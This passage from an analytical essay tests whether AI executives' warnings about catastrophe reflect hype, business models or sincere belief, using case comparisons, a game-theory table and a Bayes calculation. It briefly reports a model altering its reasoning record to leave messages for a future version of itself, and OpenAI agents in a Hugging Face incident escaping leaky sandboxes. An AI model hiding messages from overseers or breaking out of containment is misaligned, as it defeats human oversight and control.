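(xAI gives no clear result for the business model because its new owner, SpaceX, has other products but was also looking for investors.)

The simple hype explanation fits worst. The business-model and open-weights explanations fit better, but some of the cases they fit are companies that said nothing, as most companies do. Saeri and colleagues found that none of the world's 100 largest listed companies acknowledged the danger of developers racing each other at the expense of safety, although several of those companies are in the race. Without the three silent chief executives, the business-model explanation fits four cases and fails to fit one, while the open-weights explanation fits three and fails to fit one, a difference too small to favor either.

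No case contradicts the prior-beliefs explanation, but it has hardly been tested. Only Altman and Musk had clearly stated a view on catastrophe before they had much to gain or lose from it. Altman then played the danger down for almost three years, so in July 2026 only Musk would have fit the explanation. Even Musk isn't a perfect test, because he had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, as Business Insider's *Google* mentions.

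A looser rule would include early views from people who already had a stake. Shane Legg has been worried for years, while Sundar Pichai and Jeff Bezos have long been optimistic. According to Obsolete, Bezos called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018 and said in 2023 that AI was much more likely to save people than destroy them. But these men's records don't show whether the belief or the business came first. The looser rule would also include Mustafa Suleyman, who changed his message completely.

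### Comparisons that hold the business fixed

A few pairs of companies are much more informative than a count that weights every company equally, because the companies in each pair differ in only one or two of the relevant ways.

Anthropic, Mistral and Z.ai all work only on AI. Anthropic keeps its weights closed and Mistral publishes most of its models, so the open-weights explanation correctly predicts that Amodei warns of catastrophe and Mensch dismisses the danger. But Z.ai also publishes weights, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, disagrees with Mensch. Something other than weights policy may therefore separate Mensch from Amodei. This only weakens the open-weights explanation, because Peng Zhang's record is thin and rests mainly on one signature.

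Hassabis and Pichai have worked for the same company, Google, with the same commercial interests and the same weights policy, but only Hassabis regularly warns of catastrophe. Pichai doesn't seem to find the idea absurd. He told the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that the downside of AI was "that humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The remark comes from a paywalled part of the programme, and Obsolete credits Jason Aten with finding it and writing it up. Pichai has rarely volunteered anything like it since.

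Microsoft and Meta are split the same way. At all three established companies, the chief executive is "mixed", while the person who leads the AI work, or did until recently, warns. This pattern suggests that commercial interest affects how often people mention the danger, but not that they invented it for commercial reasons, because the people with the widest commercial responsibilities talk about it least.

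Meta's change over time also suggests that individuals influence a company's position. Its main business and founder stayed the same, but the clearest change in its position came when Alexandr Wang, who warns of the danger, replaced LeCun, who dismisses it, as the company's best-known voice on AI.

In three of these four comparisons, people disagreed even though their companies were in much the same commercial position. Their disagreement must come from either what they believe or what their jobs require of them.

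### Whether the message follows the person or the job

LeCun, Wang, Suleyman and Geoffrey Hinton all changed or left jobs during this debate. If their messages came from their employers, those messages should have changed when they moved or left.

Yann LeCun left Meta after twelve years, seven as chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs, which builds AI for the physical world (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). His view of AI risk did not change. In October 2026 he said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he was equally calm about the attack on Hugging Face. He said that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what people asked and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

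LeCun kept his view after leaving the job, but he may not have held it before he started. According to Obsolete, when Zuckerberg tried to quieten Musk in 2014, he brought LeCun along for support. LeCun had already been at Facebook for about a year by then.

The hype explanation also fits poorly with what LeCun now says about Amodei. LeCun is the best-known proponent of its regulatory capture version, but he no longer seems to think that Amodei is only pretending. He told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". A deluded person believes what he says, and someone who only wanted publicity would be unlikely to keep up a terrible marketing campaign. LeCun still thinks the warnings could lead to regulatory capture, which worries him more than extinction. That is consistent with Amodei being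 sincere, since a sincere person can also persuade lawmakers to pass rules that happen to protect his company.

Wang warned of catastrophe before he joined Meta and continued to do so afterwards, although Meta had long been the leading American company among those that dismissed such warnings. His focus shifted from misuse by rogue actors in 2025 to losing control of self-improving AI in 2026. The later warning was less awkward for Meta, which was about to resume publishing model weights, because published weights mainly add to the danger of misuse. This may be a coincidence, since self-improving AI had also become a more pressing subject by then.

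Suleyman is the most complicated case. In 2015, when he, Hassabis and Legg all worked for Google, *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015) called the safety of AI something everyone should think about "very seriously". But in a talk that Business Insider covered, Suleyman said existential risk had become "a real distraction". Eight years later, when he was running Inflection AI, a start-up that needed investors, he called it a "completely bonkers distraction" (Confino, 2023, *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’*). The business-model explanation predicts that he would start warning after he left Google for a start-up, but he didn't.

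He began to warn plainly only in November 2025, about twenty months after joining Microsoft. By September 2026 he was calling the control of superintelligence "the greatest challenge that we face in the 21st century", according to Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (2026). The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that around the start of December he said of advanced AI that "if we can't align it we should not build it".

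Neither his employers nor his early views explain this well. His position was partly consistent, since in 2023 he already wanted limits on AI that improves itself and suggested that governments might license such work as they license the handling of anthrax. As that kind of AI came closer, he may have stopped seeing the danger as a distraction. In September 2026 he pointed to OpenAI's discovery that a model had altered the record of its own reasoning to leave messages for a future version of itself, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. The discovery came after his warnings began, but it may have strengthened them.

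Swoboda and colleagues recount that Hinton left Google mainly to speak freely, so his job seems to have limited what he could say. If Google had seen warnings of extinction as useful publicity, he would have had little reason to leave before giving them. He was 75 and already famous, so he probably had less to lose by resigning than a younger researcher would have had.

None of the four began warning of catastrophe when they joined a company that seemed likely to profit from such warnings. However, none of them joined Anthropic or OpenAI, where the hype explanation most strongly predicts such a change, and four famous people are a very small sample.

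Commercial interest can also affect what a company says through hiring and promotion. Even if every employee is sincere, managers can choose people whose real opinions suit the business. The message can change this way without anyone planning it. Meta apparently wanted Wang because it was behind its rivals, but hiring him also brought his opinions into the company.

### When rivals profit from opposite messages

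Garrison Lovely's argument about the companies that do not warn of catastrophe holds only if a message that benefits one company would also benefit the others. This can be false even if the companies are identical, because the value of a message may depend on whether a rival already uses it.

In a hypothetical market, two identical firms sell AI to 100 customers. Sixty customers prefer a firm that warns of catastrophe, and 40 prefer one that reassures them. If both firms choose the same message, they share the customers who like it and lose the rest. Each firm tries only to get as many customers as it can.

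| | Firm B warns | Firm B reassures |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A warns** | 30 customers each | A gets 60, B gets 40 |
| **Firm A reassures** | A gets 40, B gets 60 | 20 customers each |

If B warns, A gets 40 customers by reassuring people and only 30 by warning too. If B reassures, A gets 60 by warning and only 20 by reassuring too. Each firm does best by choosing the message its rival hasn't chosen, and once they differ, neither gains by changing. They disagree only because it is profitable, but an observer who assumed that hype would make every company say the same thing might wrongly conclude that at least one of them was speaking from conviction.

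The two firms would choose different messages only if the market were fairly evenly divided and customers cared a good deal about the message. If more than two-thirds of customers preferred warnings, each firm would get more customers by splitting that group than by taking all the others, so both would warn. Both would also warn if more than half of the customers who wanted reassurance would buy from a firm that warned when they had no alternative. Most people who buy AI probably care more about price and quality, as Ecosia did when it dropped Mistral. The game may describe competition for investors or researchers better than competition for customers.

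Some evidence suggests that AI companies think in these terms. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* quotes a leaked memo that described Anthropic's story as "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that an elite should control AI. The memo is attributed to Denise Dresser, who is responsible for sales as OpenAI's chief revenue officer. If the memo is genuine, at least one senior person at OpenAI saw Anthropic's warnings as something to sell against. Altman made almost the same contrast in public when he mocked the Claude Mythos announcement, and Zuckerberg made it again in his August letter.

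The events of September 2026 fit the game less well. Amodei became more alarmed, which should have made reassurance more valuable to his rivals. Zuckerberg and Huang offered reassurance, but Altman, who runs Anthropic's closest competitor, stopped doing so and agreed with Amodei, as did Hassabis and Musk. Suleyman told Fortune that it was time for the leading developers to coordinate on safety, which would mean telling outsiders how capable their models were (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*).

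A supporter of the differentiation explanation could reply that the attack on Hugging Face changed the market. If it moved more than two-thirds of the audience towards warnings, both firms in the game would warn. That is possible, but the supporter would need separate evidence about the audience, such as surveys of customers or investors. Without it, the explanation fits whether rivals agree or disagree, so neither result can count against it.

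### How much the variation should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. It multiplies how likely each hypothesis seemed beforehand by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

The evidence here is that some companies' leaders warn while others stay silent or dismiss the danger. Three hypotheses could explain it:

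- **Uniform hype:** warnings help any AI company, so companies issue them.
- **Differentiated hype:** warnings help some companies and reassurance helps others, and each says what pays.
- **Belief:** leaders mostly say what they currently think. This is broader than the prior-beliefs explanation because it allows people to change their minds, as Suleyman apparently did.

The probabilities in the second and third columns are illustrative. Nobody has measured them.

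| Hypothesis | Probability beforehand | Chance of seeing this variation | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform hype | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.08 |
| Differentiated hype | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.42 |
| Belief | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.50 |

The probability of uniform hype falls from a third to about a twelfth, because the silence of so many companies would be surprising if that explanation were true. Both other hypotheses predict disagreement, so the variation barely separates them. Belief ends up slightly ahead only because the assumed chance of disagreement was 0.6 under belief and 0.5 under the other hypothesis, and swapping the two numbers would reverse the order.

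A committed critic would also have good reason to remain critical. Suppose she starts by giving differentiated hype a probability of 0.7, belief 0.2 and uniform hype 0.1. After the same calculation, the probability of differentiated hype rises to about 0.73 and that of belief to 0.25, while that of uniform hype falls to 0.02. She should stop saying that every AI company profits from fear, but she can keep saying that Anthropic does.

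Other evidence, especially what leaders say in private, could separate belief from differentiated hype. If a company used fear as a sales pitch, its leaders should sound calmer in private than in public. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things carefully for the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the warning "is not a marketing stunt".

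If such testimony is three times as likely when the leaders are sincere as under either kind of hype, the probability of the belief explanation rises from the table's 0.50 to 0.75, and the probability of differentiated hype falls from 0.42 to 0.21. If the testimony is only one and a half times as likely, the probability of the belief explanation rises to 0.60.

The smaller increase seems more reasonable for Coxon's word alone. He was frightened and may have noticed fear more readily than confidence, and he could describe only the people he had met at two companies. The unnamed employee whom Lovely quoted gave a similar account, but that employee and Coxon may have known the same executives, so their accounts shouldn't count as independent evidence. OpenAI's early emails are better evidence because their writers didn't expect the public to read them, but the emails can't show what Altman thinks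 now.

### What twelve companies cannot settle

The sample of twelve companies is small, and only six have both a clear policy on weights and a chief executive with a clear label. Three of those six chief executives warn, including the chief executives of both companies with closed weights. Assigning the three "warn" labels at random would give one to each closed company a fifth of the time. The evidence for the business-model explanation is no stronger. Of the eight companies usable for that comparison, all three that warn are AI-only, which would happen by chance about 18% of the time.

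The companies aren't independent either. Musk invested in DeepMind and then founded OpenAI with Altman and others, Amodei worked at OpenAI before he started Anthropic, and Suleyman founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg. Most of the leaders who warn therefore belong to one small circle whose members have worked together or funded each other's research. They may have persuaded one another, for good reasons or bad. If so, several of the matching records in the table have a common origin, and there are well under twelve independent cases.

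The explanations fit better when combined. The rule that all the companies that warn are AI-only and have closed weights fits seven companies, fails for one (Z.ai) and gives unclear results for four. This rule makes commercial sense, but it is easy to find a rule that fits a dozen cases after seeing the answers. It would be more persuasive if it correctly predicted what a new company would say, or what Mistral would say if it closed all its models.

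How well each explanation fits also depends on how the companies are labelled. If the labels were based on the companies' own statements instead of their chief executives', Z.ai would fit the open-weights explanation and Google would not, because both are silent but only Z.ai publishes weights. Single labels also hide contradictions. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it treats the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic", according to the Future of Life Institute, when Altman's record was mixed. Obsolete reports that Huang, who says he has never worried about AI, also said in 2023 that no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop".

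Silence is the hardest label to interpret. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may recognise and manage a risk without saying so, perhaps to keep a competitive advantage, and that another may mention a risk as an empty gesture.

At most of these companies, as at Mistral, it is uncertain whether leaders' views shaped the company's strategy or the strategy shaped their views. People often adopt opinions that make their work seem worthwhile without noticing. Amodei may sincerely believe that careful developers must stay in the lead, and Mensch may sincerely believe that published models are safer. Counting labels can't establish how either man came to his belief.

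A company can have more than one motive at once, although the use of Bayes' rule above treats the hypotheses as alternatives. When Suleyman attacked the way Anthropic trains Claude, he expressed a fear about control and also presented Microsoft as the more sensible developer. Albergotti argues that safety and commercial concerns are fundamentally similar, because an unpredictable model is a problem both for people worried about safety and for a company trying to sell it to businesses.

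A commercial motive is also too easy to find after the event. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that when the two companies talked about a possible slowdown in June 2026, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, thought it looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to answer a public backlash. On his reading, the companies were trying to calm people before a share sale, whereas the sales version of the hype hypothesis says they are trying to frighten them. Either could be true of a particular statement, but a critic needs to say beforehand which one a company's interests require.
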